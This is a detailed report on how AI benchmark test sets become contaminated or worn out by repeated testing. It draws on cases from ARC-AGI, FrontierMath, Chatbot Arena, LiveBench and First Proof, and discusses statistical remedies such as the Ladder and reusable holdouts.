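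ARC-AGI-2 matched its evaluation sets more closely. ARC Prize limited the public, semi-private and private sets to tasks that at least two people had solved, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The sets therefore share a minimum standard, though one could still contain more of the tasks that only just met it. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that a system built around commercial models scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. Its developer had tuned it on the public tasks and interprets the 3-point gap as a sign of limited overfitting.

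That reading may be right, but the gap is weak evidence for it. Each set has only 120 tasks, so the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points. The true gap could be between zero and about 14 points, or the semi-private set could even be easier for this system. The developer also ran the system on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, having used no ARC-AGI-1 tasks to design it, and it scored 94.5%. That test guards against tuning by the developer, but the companies behind the underlying models may have trained them on ARC puzzles.

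Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, think this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. A model that has trained on many public ARC puzzles will also do better on hidden ones of the same style, so its public and hidden scores both rise and no gap appears between them. Chollet and colleagues could not say how large the rise was. A gap between two equally hard sets can therefore show that a model knows particular public items, but not that its developer prepared it for the whole style of test.

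ARC Prize changed its approach for the next version. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a small public set that only demonstrates the format, and hidden sets that are deliberately harder and different in kind, so training on the public puzzles should help less. But a gap between public and hidden scores on ARC-AGI-3 is almost useless for detecting leaks, because the hidden puzzles are harder by design.

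SWE-bench Pro, the test by Deng and colleagues, has splits of both kinds. Its 1,865 programming tasks consist of 731 public ones, 276 from the private code of startups, and 858 held out from other public projects. These are scores from 2025 for the two models that the researchers ran on both the public and the startup tasks:

| Model | Public tasks | Startup tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41.8% | 15.7% | 26.1 points |
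| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% | 33.6 points |

The startup tasks come from different software, and Deng and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of company code, so it would be a mistake to blame drops this large on leaks. But if harder tasks were the only cause, two models with almost the same public score should have fallen by similar amounts, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell 7.5 points further than GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 may have benefited more from familiarity with the public projects, or GPT-5 may be better at this kind of company software. The difference could also be due to chance, since it is only about two standard errors.

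The 858 held-out tasks are better suited to finding a leak, because Deng and colleagues chose them to resemble the public ones. Their 2025 paper gives no scores for the held-out tasks, which they are saving to test later models for overfitting.

### FrontierMath and its funder

A private test set may still be visible to one of the companies it ranks. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2.0%. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. It could see the statements and solutions, except for a reserve of 50 problems still in preparation, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and didn't get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many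 of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying for them.

A comment by Epoch AI's staff on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* says that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the reserved problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In April 2025, Epoch AI's own test put o3 at about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model and that the set of problems had changed since, so the lower score doesn't prove a leak either.

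Later models give a more direct comparison. By the time of GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI could see all 290 private problem statements in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it could see 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. The scores below come from Epoch AI's posts on GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5 Pro and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. All are from the first version of the test, before Epoch AI corrected errors in it.

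| Model and tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved among reserved problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI couldn't see, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting. But the three results aren't independent, because the models were tested on the same 48 problems. If the reserved problems were easier or contained fewer errors, that could hide a modest benefit from access to the others. Testing models from companies that had seen none of the problems could settle this. If those models also did much better on the reserved problems, that would mean the two groups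 differ in difficulty.

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the 53 whose solutions it lacked. Epoch AI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant, and its standard error is about 7.5 points. But 53 problems are too few to be reassuring, because the results are compatible with anything from no benefit to a benefit of 20 points. OpenAI had the statements of those 53 problems, so the comparison can show only whether having the solutions helped. The 20 reserved problems in Tier 4, which OpenAI hadn't seen, are a stricter test.

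GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, and its developer's access to some of the problems is unlikely to have raised that score much. The corrections removed only 7 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 reserved ones, which the developer couldn't access, should remain. If the score covers all the private problems, the model must have solved nearly all the reserved ones too. This supports the conclusion that this private test is saturated because models can do the mathematics.

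### Private content, public design

Truong and colleagues argue for hiding a benchmark's *content* and publishing its *design*. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking an answer and the formula for the total score. The design is the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it.

Their first model is the SAT, the American university admission test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions confidential but publishes what the test covers, why, and how well scores predict students' later grades. A university can therefore judge whether SAT scores are useful to it without seeing next month's questions.

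Their second model is the face-recognition testing of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vendors submit their software, and NIST runs it on images that it keeps secret, often even after the test is over. It then publishes detailed reports, which include differences in error rates between groups of people. NIST sells no face-recognition software, which makes its results easier to trust. Because NIST runs the software itself, vendors also can't log the test images. AI evaluators could copy this procedure only if developers let them run models on independent machines, as ARC Prize does with its private set.

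No AI benchmark that Truong and colleagues examined fully meets their standard. Stanford documents HELM's design thoroughly but publishes nearly all its questions. Scale AI keeps the questions for its private leaderboards hidden but describes the tasks only broadly.

One objection to private content is that outsiders can't find its errors. FutureHouse could check Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. FrontierMath's problems were private, and a year and a half passed after its announcement before Epoch AI reported that about a third of them appeared to have fatal errors. Publishing the design wouldn't have helped outsiders find these errors, because they were in individual problems and answers.

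Keeping a test set private also prevents other researchers from reproducing a result or studying which questions a model failed. They have to trust the owner, who may have an interest in the outcome. Scale AI tests the models of companies that may also buy its training data, and Epoch AI depended on funding from OpenAI and needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it. Some critics therefore prefer to publish the whole test set and constantly add new questions to limit contamination.

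Third-party audits solve part of this problem. An auditor with no stake in the scores can check the hidden items, rerun some of the models and publish an error rate without publishing the questions. Any auditor could leak the questions, but showing them to a few people under a confidentiality agreement is much less risky than publishing them. An audit should also cover who owns the items and who has seen them, which Epoch AI disclosed only after the o3 result.

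Evaluators can also publish a sample of items that matches the hidden set in difficulty. Artificial Analysis did this for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge and of how often models guess wrongly. It adjusted the public sample so that models get similar accuracy and rates of wrong guesses on both sets. Outsiders can look for faulty questions in the sample and rerun models on it. But they can't assume that the hidden set has the same share of faulty questions, because Artificial Analysis matched the scores, not the quality of the answer keys. They could estimate that share if the sample were a random selection of the hidden items.

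A public sample matched to the hidden set is also useful after it leaks. Models at first score about the same on both sets, so if later models do better on the public one, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to be the cause, and the gap is an estimate of how much the public score is inflated.

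## How does repeated testing wear out a hidden test set?

A hidden test set can lose its value even if no item leaks, because every score gives the developer a little information about the items. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model, gets 61% and 63%, and keeps the second. That version may be better, or it may happen to suit these items. After many such choices, the model fits the hidden set better than it fits other items of the same kind. Researchers call this *adaptive overfitting*.

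### The best of 27 variants

Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model, and each would score 50% on an unlimited supply of items. On a hidden set of 1,000 items, each variant's score has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be 2 standard errors above the true value. The top score is therefore about 53%, and a developer that reports only this score overstates its model's performance by about 3 points.

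Variants of one model usually share most of their training, so they tend to fail the same items. If their errors have correlation ρ, the expected excess in the best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it to 1.6 points. The excess is larger on shorter tests. With 120 items, as in the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, the best of 27 independent variants would score about 9 points too high.

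Exposing most of this luck takes new items, because the items that happened to suit the winner will still suit it on a second run. The calculation also assumes that the variants are equally good. If their true scores vary as much as their luck does, about half of the winner's lead over the average variant is real.

### When each submission depends on the last

In this example the developer chose all 27 variants before seeing any scores. For k submissions fixed in advance and n items, the largest error grows roughly like

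√( log k / n )

Extra submissions are fairly harmless because the margin of error depends on the logarithm of their number. With 1,000 test items, there is at least a 95% chance that all 27 scores are within 5.9 points of their true values. With 1,000 submissions instead of 27, the margin rises only to 7.3 points.

This protection fails if the developer uses earlier scores to design later submissions. In the worst case, the error then grows like

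√( k / n )

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions and keeps the sets that score at least 50%. For each question, the attacker then submits the answer that most of these sets gave. Each set agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. A rough calculation for 1,000 questions gives these scores:

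| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote | Majority vote on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

The attack works even when the questions are hidden, because a program can derive its random answers from the text of each question it receives. It may also work when the scores are rounded, since Blum and Hardt's proof holds even if each reported score is off by up to 1/√n on a test of n items, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 items.

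### Giving the developer less feedback

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a *reusable holdout*, a hidden set that answers many queries without wearing out. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden set. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, the developer receives the hidden-set score with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member, in this case any one test item.

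The number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden items, provided that the developer doesn't overfit too often. The limit on overfitted queries grows with the square of the number of items. Someone evaluating AI models could use a matched public sample in place of the training data. But if that sample had leaked, most models would score higher on it than on the hidden set, and the algorithm would soon use up its allowance of noisy answers.

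Blum and Hardt's method, the *Ladder*, needs only the hidden set. It reports a new score only if that score beats the developer's previous best by a fixed margin, and it rounds the reported score to a multiple of the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the best score so far is 70%. Submissions that score 64% or 71% both get the reply "70%", and one that scores 72.4% gets "72%". The developer can't tell whether a small change helped, so they can't accumulate small gains that come from luck.

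Why does this work? If b bits are enough to record all the replies so far, there are at most 2ᵇ possible histories, and so at most 2ᵇ submissions that the developer might make next. The formula for submissions fixed in advance then applies with 2ᵇ in place of k, which makes the error grow like √(b/n). An ordinary leaderboard adds several bits with every score. Under the Ladder, the reported score can rise only about 1/η times, where η is the margin, so b is roughly (log k)/η. A larger margin leaks less but makes the reported score less precise. The best balance gives an error of about

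( log k / n )^(1/3)

For 1,000 submissions and 1,000 items, this comes to 19 points, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee is therefore too weak to help much with a typical AI benchmark, though the Ladder can do much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. Their attack, run on 4,000 random labels, strongly inflated scores on an ordinary leaderboard but had little effect on the Ladder. On 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, the Ladder moved no top-ten entry by more than two places.

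Small tests and multiple accounts remain a problem. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls, so if a company tested under ten names, the test would need ten times as many items to keep the same guarantee.

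### ImageNet and Kaggle: less overfitting than feared

Researchers tuned image classifiers on the same test images for almost a decade. To find out how much this had inflated the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took images from the original sources and followed the original labelling procedures as closely as they could.

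Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. If tuning to the old images had caused the drops, later models should have dropped more, because their developers had more earlier results to learn from. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the better models tended to drop less, especially on CIFAR-10:

| Benchmark and model | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
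| ImageNet: AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet: best model on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10: best model on the original images | 98.4% | 95.5% |

Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. When they selected only the images whose labels the most annotators had agreed with, models scored about 2 points higher on the new ImageNet test than on the original. Their results can't rule out a drop in accuracy that affected all models equally.

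Percentages may also make the result look slightly better than it is. The best models were close to the maximum on the old CIFAR-10 images, so their lead over weaker models had more room to grow on the harder new ones. On the Rasch scale, the gap between the weaker and the stronger model in each pair above is about a tenth smaller on the new images than on the old. Mild overfitting or a different mix of easy and hard images could explain that, but in either case most of the progress was real.

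Kaggle contests provide a cleaner test because they usually split the items at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores during the contest, and the private scores decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests. The largest it examined in detail had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public items. One attacker with that many submissions could have raised the public score of random guesses by about 8 points, but the contestants' public and private scores nearly matched.

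The researchers did find signs of mild overfitting. In some contests, the top tenth of submissions had more unusual gaps than each team's first submission, as we would expect if teams had adapted to the public scores. In one large contest, the top submissions scored about 1 point too high. Larger gaps came mainly from contests with very small test sets or splits that weren't properly random.

These contestants were mostly trying to build good models, not to attack the leaderboard. Many used similar methods, which limits how much they can gain by choosing among submissions. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may also follow the Ladder unknowingly if they build only on results that clearly beat the previous best. People who deliberately try to raise the public score can do more damage. In a physics contest described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), a team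 that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score led the public leaderboard but finished eighth.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on test reuse make results more reliable, but they also suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protecting against overfitting. Most hidden sets that AI evaluators use are far smaller. The corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, has 41 private problems, so the Kaggle results give little reason to think it is protected from overfitting.

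### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people write a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them. People keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed test set to wear out, but a company can still test many variants of a model and publish only the luckiest result.

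*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million Arena comparisons and found that Arena let companies test model variants anonymously without publishing the scores of those they didn't release. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4. The study found no private variants from academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

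*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured the advantage of submitting a model several times and publishing only the best score by entering one model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap. The difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score benefits from chance differences.

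Each of these two scores had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is compatible because more votes make each score less noisy. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent sizes, with about 100 points for 10 variants in the summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. LMArena says that Singh and colleagues chose the spread between variants arbitrarily.

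Gains of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like the variants. LMArena argues that helping a company find its best model is good, which is fair if the company then releases that model. But Meta's entry was a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to voters, and LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the publicly released version to the leaderboard separately.

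Testing more variants also gives a company more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment still shows how training on a test's typical prompts can raise scores on that kind of test without a similar improvement elsewhere.

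Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it began marking a score as "preliminary" if the company had tested the model anonymously before release, until the model has enough new votes. New votes reduce the bias, which is an advantage over a fixed hidden set, but if the old votes still count, an equal number of new ones removes only half of it. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and requires a company that wants a score before its official release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

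According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several model variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to set a public limit on how many a company could test at once, such as three.

### Rules for running a hidden test

A submission limit reduces the selection effect. If a company tested three equally good variants instead of 27, its best score on 1,000 items would be about 1.3 points too high instead of 3. The limit should apply to each company over a fixed period, because otherwise a company could use several accounts or test three variants at a time all year.

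Reporting coarser scores makes each submission less informative. Rounding to the nearest percentage point is too fine to help much on a test of 1,000 items, so a rule like the Ladder's is better. The evaluator can still publish an exact score for the model the company finally releases. However, developers can't see small real improvements when scores are coarse. This drawback is greatest on a nearly saturated test, where all the remaining improvements are small.

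An evaluator can get a fair score for the chosen model from a second hidden set that it rarely uses. Suppose the evaluator uses 1,000 items for routine tests and keeps 500 in reserve. If the best of 27 variants scores 53% on the first set and 50% on the second, the 3-point gap doesn't prove overfitting, because its standard error is 2.7 points. The evaluator should therefore publish the reserve score as the main result instead of using it only to detect overfitting. The reserve also wears out if developers use its scores to choose their next models, so the evaluator will eventually have to replace it.

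Companies should also disclose how many variants they tested and what each one scored. If 27 scores are spread no more widely than chance would produce, readers can discount the winner's lead as luck. If the spread is much wider, some variants are probably better. Disclosure requires no new test items, but an evaluator can enforce it only for tests it runs itself, because it can't see how many variants a company first tried on a similar in-house test.

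## Does a steady supply of new questions keep a benchmark useful?

A hidden test set becomes less useful as developers keep getting scores from it, so its owner will eventually need new questions. Some benchmark makers plan for this from the start by collecting questions from dated public sources such as programming contests, or by commissioning a batch from experts and using it once. Others generate questions from templates or ask people to write questions that fool a model.

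A question written after a model was trained can't have leaked into its training data, so a steady supply of new questions protects scores from inflation. New questions create headroom only if they are harder than the old ones, and most sources don't produce harder questions as models improve.

### Questions newer than the model

LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its problems from three programming contest sites: LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. As systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench* explains, each problem is labeled with its contest date. An evaluator looks up when a model's training data ended, discards all earlier problems, and scores the model on the rest. This works as long as the developer reports the training cutoff correctly and no later stage of training used newer material.

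The dates can also expose a leak. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, shortly before the model's release. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites similar results for Codeforces, where scores fell sharply on problems published after the models' cut-off dates. On earlier problems, models did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

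Scores could also drop after a certain month because the contests got harder. But then every model's score should drop in the same month, whereas leaks make each model's score drop at its own training cut-off date.

Testing models only on problems published after their training data ends leaves few problems for the newest models, which people most want to compare. Suppose the contests supply 40 problems a month. A model whose training data ended six months ago has 240 valid problems, and one whose training data ended two months ago has 80. A fair comparison can use only the 80 that are new to both. At a score of 80%, the standard error rises from 2.6 percentage points on 240 problems to 4.5 on 80.

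MathArena runs existing models on a mathematics contest soon after its problems are released, so it doesn't have to rely on reported training cut-off dates. Its makers, Balunović and colleagues (2025), found strong signs that models had already seen the problems of the 2024 AIME. But the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a score of 90% has a standard error of 5.5 points. Models released after the contest may also have trained on its problems.

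Even so, scores on LiveCodeBench have approached the maximum. There's AI For That's *LiveCodeBench* lists scores reported by developers, and the highest rose from 83.3% in December 2025 to 93.5% in April 2026. The comparison is rough because the developers may have used problems from different months. Artificial Analysis now lists LiveCodeBench among its legacy evaluations. New problems arrived each month, but contest organisers write them for human contestants, whose ability changes little from year to year.

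### LiveBench's monthly replacements

LiveBench applied the same idea to a wider range of tasks. Its first version had 18 tasks in six categories, including mathematics, coding and data analysis, and a program could check every answer. Some tasks used recent material. In one, a model had to put the shuffled sentences of a new film's synopsis back in order. Other tasks were harder versions of those in older benchmarks.

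White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest tasks and those that models found easiest. At that rate, the whole test would be replaced in about six months. They withheld new questions for a month, so about a sixth of the test was always private. To limit the work, they kept only 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard and ran each on about 200 questions a month.

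After each of the first two updates, the ranking of the models correlated above 0.997 with the previous one. The first update added 90 questions to make 1,000, and the second replaced 132, so roughly nine-tenths of the test was the same each time. White and colleagues take the correlation as evidence of consistency, but the rankings would have been similar even if the new questions favoured different models. Ranking the models on the new questions alone would have been a better check.

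Average scores fell by about 1.2% over the two updates, although just over a fifth of the questions were new. So the new questions were probably a few points harder than the rest, as the makers intended.

LiveBench has since changed much more. *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) describes LiveBench 2.0, which has seven groups of tasks, five of which test models as agents on work such as browsing, research and design. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon led with 87.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 tied at 84.9%. Neon scored 95.6% on the browsing tasks.

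These scores are well above the 30–70% range that White and colleagues loosely aimed for top models to score on each task. The best model in their 2024 paper scored 64.7%, but the rise since then doesn't measure progress because the tasks are different. Epoch AI notes that each LiveBench release has a fixed set of tasks, so models can be compared fairly within a release.

### First Proof: ten problems, used once

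Research mathematicians run First Proof, which tests AI systems on a new batch of ten unpublished problems every few months. They posted the first batch online in February 2026 and gave everyone a week. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI models together solved at least six of the problems, but that some answers were nearly impossible to check. The organisers also couldn't always tell how much people had helped the models. OpenAI (2026) at first believed its model's proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after seeing the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

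The organisers then designed a stricter procedure, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe:

1. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research, each with a proof of at most eight pages that has never been public. They may not show the problem to an AI system that stores the conversation.
2. They try each problem on several current models. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.
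3. An expert checks the human proof.
4. The organisers run every AI system themselves, with one attempt at the set, a limit of 24 hours and no human help.
5. Two or three referees grade each solution without knowing which system produced it. It passes if it needs minor revisions at most.
6. The organisers publish the problems, both sets of solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs.

Step 2 is a mild form of adversarial filtering and may disadvantage the models used for it. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, the strongest OpenAI model available, was not one of them.

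Thirty referees graded the June batch, and thirty graded the next one in October. The best system both times was ProofCouncil, a harness from an academic team that calls several commercial models many times and is built mainly on OpenAI's. In June it solved six or seven problems, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The exact number depends on how one counts solutions at the edge of "minor revisions". First Proof (2026) reports that it solved nine in October. The table also shows OpenAI's models on their own and Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3:

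| Batch and system | Solved out of 10 | Cost of the run | Plausible success rate on similar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: ProofCouncil | 6 or 7 | $3,186 | 26–93% |
| June: ChatGPT-5.5 Pro | 4 or 5 | $117 | 12–81% |
| October: ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 | 56–99.7% |
| October: GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 | 35–93% |
| October: Humanize | 0 | about $2,000 | 0–31% |

The other two systems in June cost $4,799 and $1,014. All these figures cover model use but not the referees' time.

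The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, which for June cover both possible counts. The intervals are so wide that ProofCouncil's improvement could easily be luck. Even if ProofCouncil had an 80% chance of solving each problem in both batches, it would solve at least two more in October than in June about one time in five.

Comparing systems on the same ten problems helps only a little. ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra in October may rest on two problems that only ProofCouncil solved. If the two systems were equally good, the same one would win both problems half the time. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Humanize is much less likely to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems that Humanize failed, and Humanize solved none that GPT-6 Astra failed. If these two were equally good, the same one would win all seven only one time in 64.

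An unpaired comparison would need about 29 problems to distinguish a 70% success rate from a 90% one, and about 96 to distinguish 80% from 90%. At ten new problems every few months, collecting 29 would take most of a year, and the developers would have replaced the models by then.

An unpublished problem can also be close to a published one. Problem 2 in June was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that the problem's contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already proved. He had phrased it so that nobody could apply his earlier results directly. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof, and two of them kept his labels for parts of the figure. This required enough understanding of the proof to translate it into a different setting, but the systems didn't have to find its central idea. Schwartz had worked on the original problem off and on for about four years.

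Once a batch is public, it becomes an ordinary benchmark with its answers online. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) evaluated another harness offline on the October problems. A language model checked the results against the published answers but did not review the proofs, so the grades aren't comparable with the referees' scores.

### Templates and people who try to fool models

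Experts are slow and expensive, but a program can produce new questions in seconds. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) used a program to generate new versions of questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It turned 100 of the problems into templates by marking the names and numbers that could change and adding conditions to keep the answers sensible. The program then filled in each template 50 times, which produced 50 versions of the test with 100 questions each.

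Scores varied between versions of the test. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Chance could produce gaps this large. If a model averages 80% on 100-question versions, its scores can have a standard deviation of up to 4 points, and the highest and lowest of 50 scores typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or up to 18 points.

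Most models' average scores on the new versions were below their scores on the original questions, which is better evidence of a problem. Some models may have memorised the originals. The new numbers may also have been harder to calculate with, which is why Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the answers when they built GSM1k.

The strongest models of 2024 already showed little of this effect. GPT-4o averaged 94.9% on the new versions, against 95.2% on GSM8K. The scores of models that now solve nearly all school arithmetic can't vary much either, since the standard deviation for a model that averages 99% is at most 1 point. The templates are still useful if their makers can adjust the difficulty. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added two more conditions to each problem, GPT-4o's average fell to about 88%.

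More instances of a template provide less and less new information, because a model that can solve one can usually solve the others. With k templates, m instances of each and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same template, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative is roughly

n = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a benchmark has 100 templates with 50 instances each, and results on instances of the same template have a correlation of 0.3, its 5,000 questions provide about as much information as 320 independent ones. An unlimited number of instances would raise that only to 333, so the evaluator needs new templates to learn more.

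A developer who has seen a few instances of a template can also write a similar program, generate thousands of practice questions and train a model on them. The model will then pass new instances as well as old ones, so comparing its scores on the two won't reveal the training. White and colleagues make a related point about a study that changed the numbers in MATH, a set of competition problems. Some models, including leading ones, did worse on the new problems, but these were no harder than the originals and remained very similar to problems in the training data.

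People can write more varied questions than a template can produce. Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, shows a person a model's answer as soon as they submit a question. If the model gets it wrong, other people check that the writer's own answer is right. The organisers then train a better model, partly on the collected questions, and start another round against it. People fooled the model about a third of the time in three of the first four tasks, and 44% of the time in the fourth, recognising hate speech.

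When people write questions to fool a target model, the questions get harder as the model improves, unlike those from contests or fixed templates. But the target model's particular weaknesses shape the questions, as in any adversarial filtering. The writers also have to be able to fool the model. Members of the public could fool the language models of 2021, but writing a hard science question for a current model may require years of training in the subject.

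### New questions can saturate at once

New questions may keep a benchmark useful for only a short time. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions between April and mid-May 2026, most of them during a three-day workshop. Five leading models made one attempt each, which left 41 questions unsolved. Three of the models then made 20 attempts each, which left 16. Finally, two models that spend longer on each problem made three attempts each, which left only two.

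The paper appeared in early June. No single model scored 98% on one attempt, so the question set could probably still distinguish between models for a while. But models could answer almost all of the questions, even though the questions were only weeks old.

Replacing a benchmark's questions isn't enough to keep it useful if the new ones are no harder. Suppose the best model scores 70% on a benchmark, and the best models' ability rises by one unit on the Rasch scale every six months. If the makers replace every question each month with a new one of the same difficulty, the best score will be 86% after six months, 95% after a year and 98% after 18 months. The scores would be the same if the makers never replaced a question and none leaked.

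To keep the best score at 70%, the makers would have to raise the difficulty of new questions by one unit every six months. But if they replace a sixth of the questions each month and set only the new ones at the right difficulty, the rest will be up to five months out of date, and the best score will settle at about 78%. LiveBench's policy of replacing the easiest tasks early should reduce this lag.

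### Is the new round harder or easier?

If each round has different questions, a change in scores may come from the models or from the questions. First Proof changed its rules in every round as well:

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Pass or fail from four grades | Scores from −1 to 1 |
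| Problems solved by at least one system | At least 6 | 7 | 10 |

The longer proofs suggest that the October problems were harder, but proof length is a crude measure of difficulty. The contributors' estimates may not be much better. Problem 5 in the June set took its three contributors four to five weeks, yet one system solved it with a method that impressed the referees. Problem 4 took Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work, but no system made substantial progress on it. In a set of ten, replacing one problem like problem 4 with one like problem 5 could change a score by 10 points.

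The new scoring affected the results too. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, submitting an answer raises a system's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Siege, Anthropic's entry in October, submitted five answers and got three right. Under the June rules, it could have answered the other five problems without risking any points. Its three correct answers therefore don't show how many problems it would have solved if it had tried them all.

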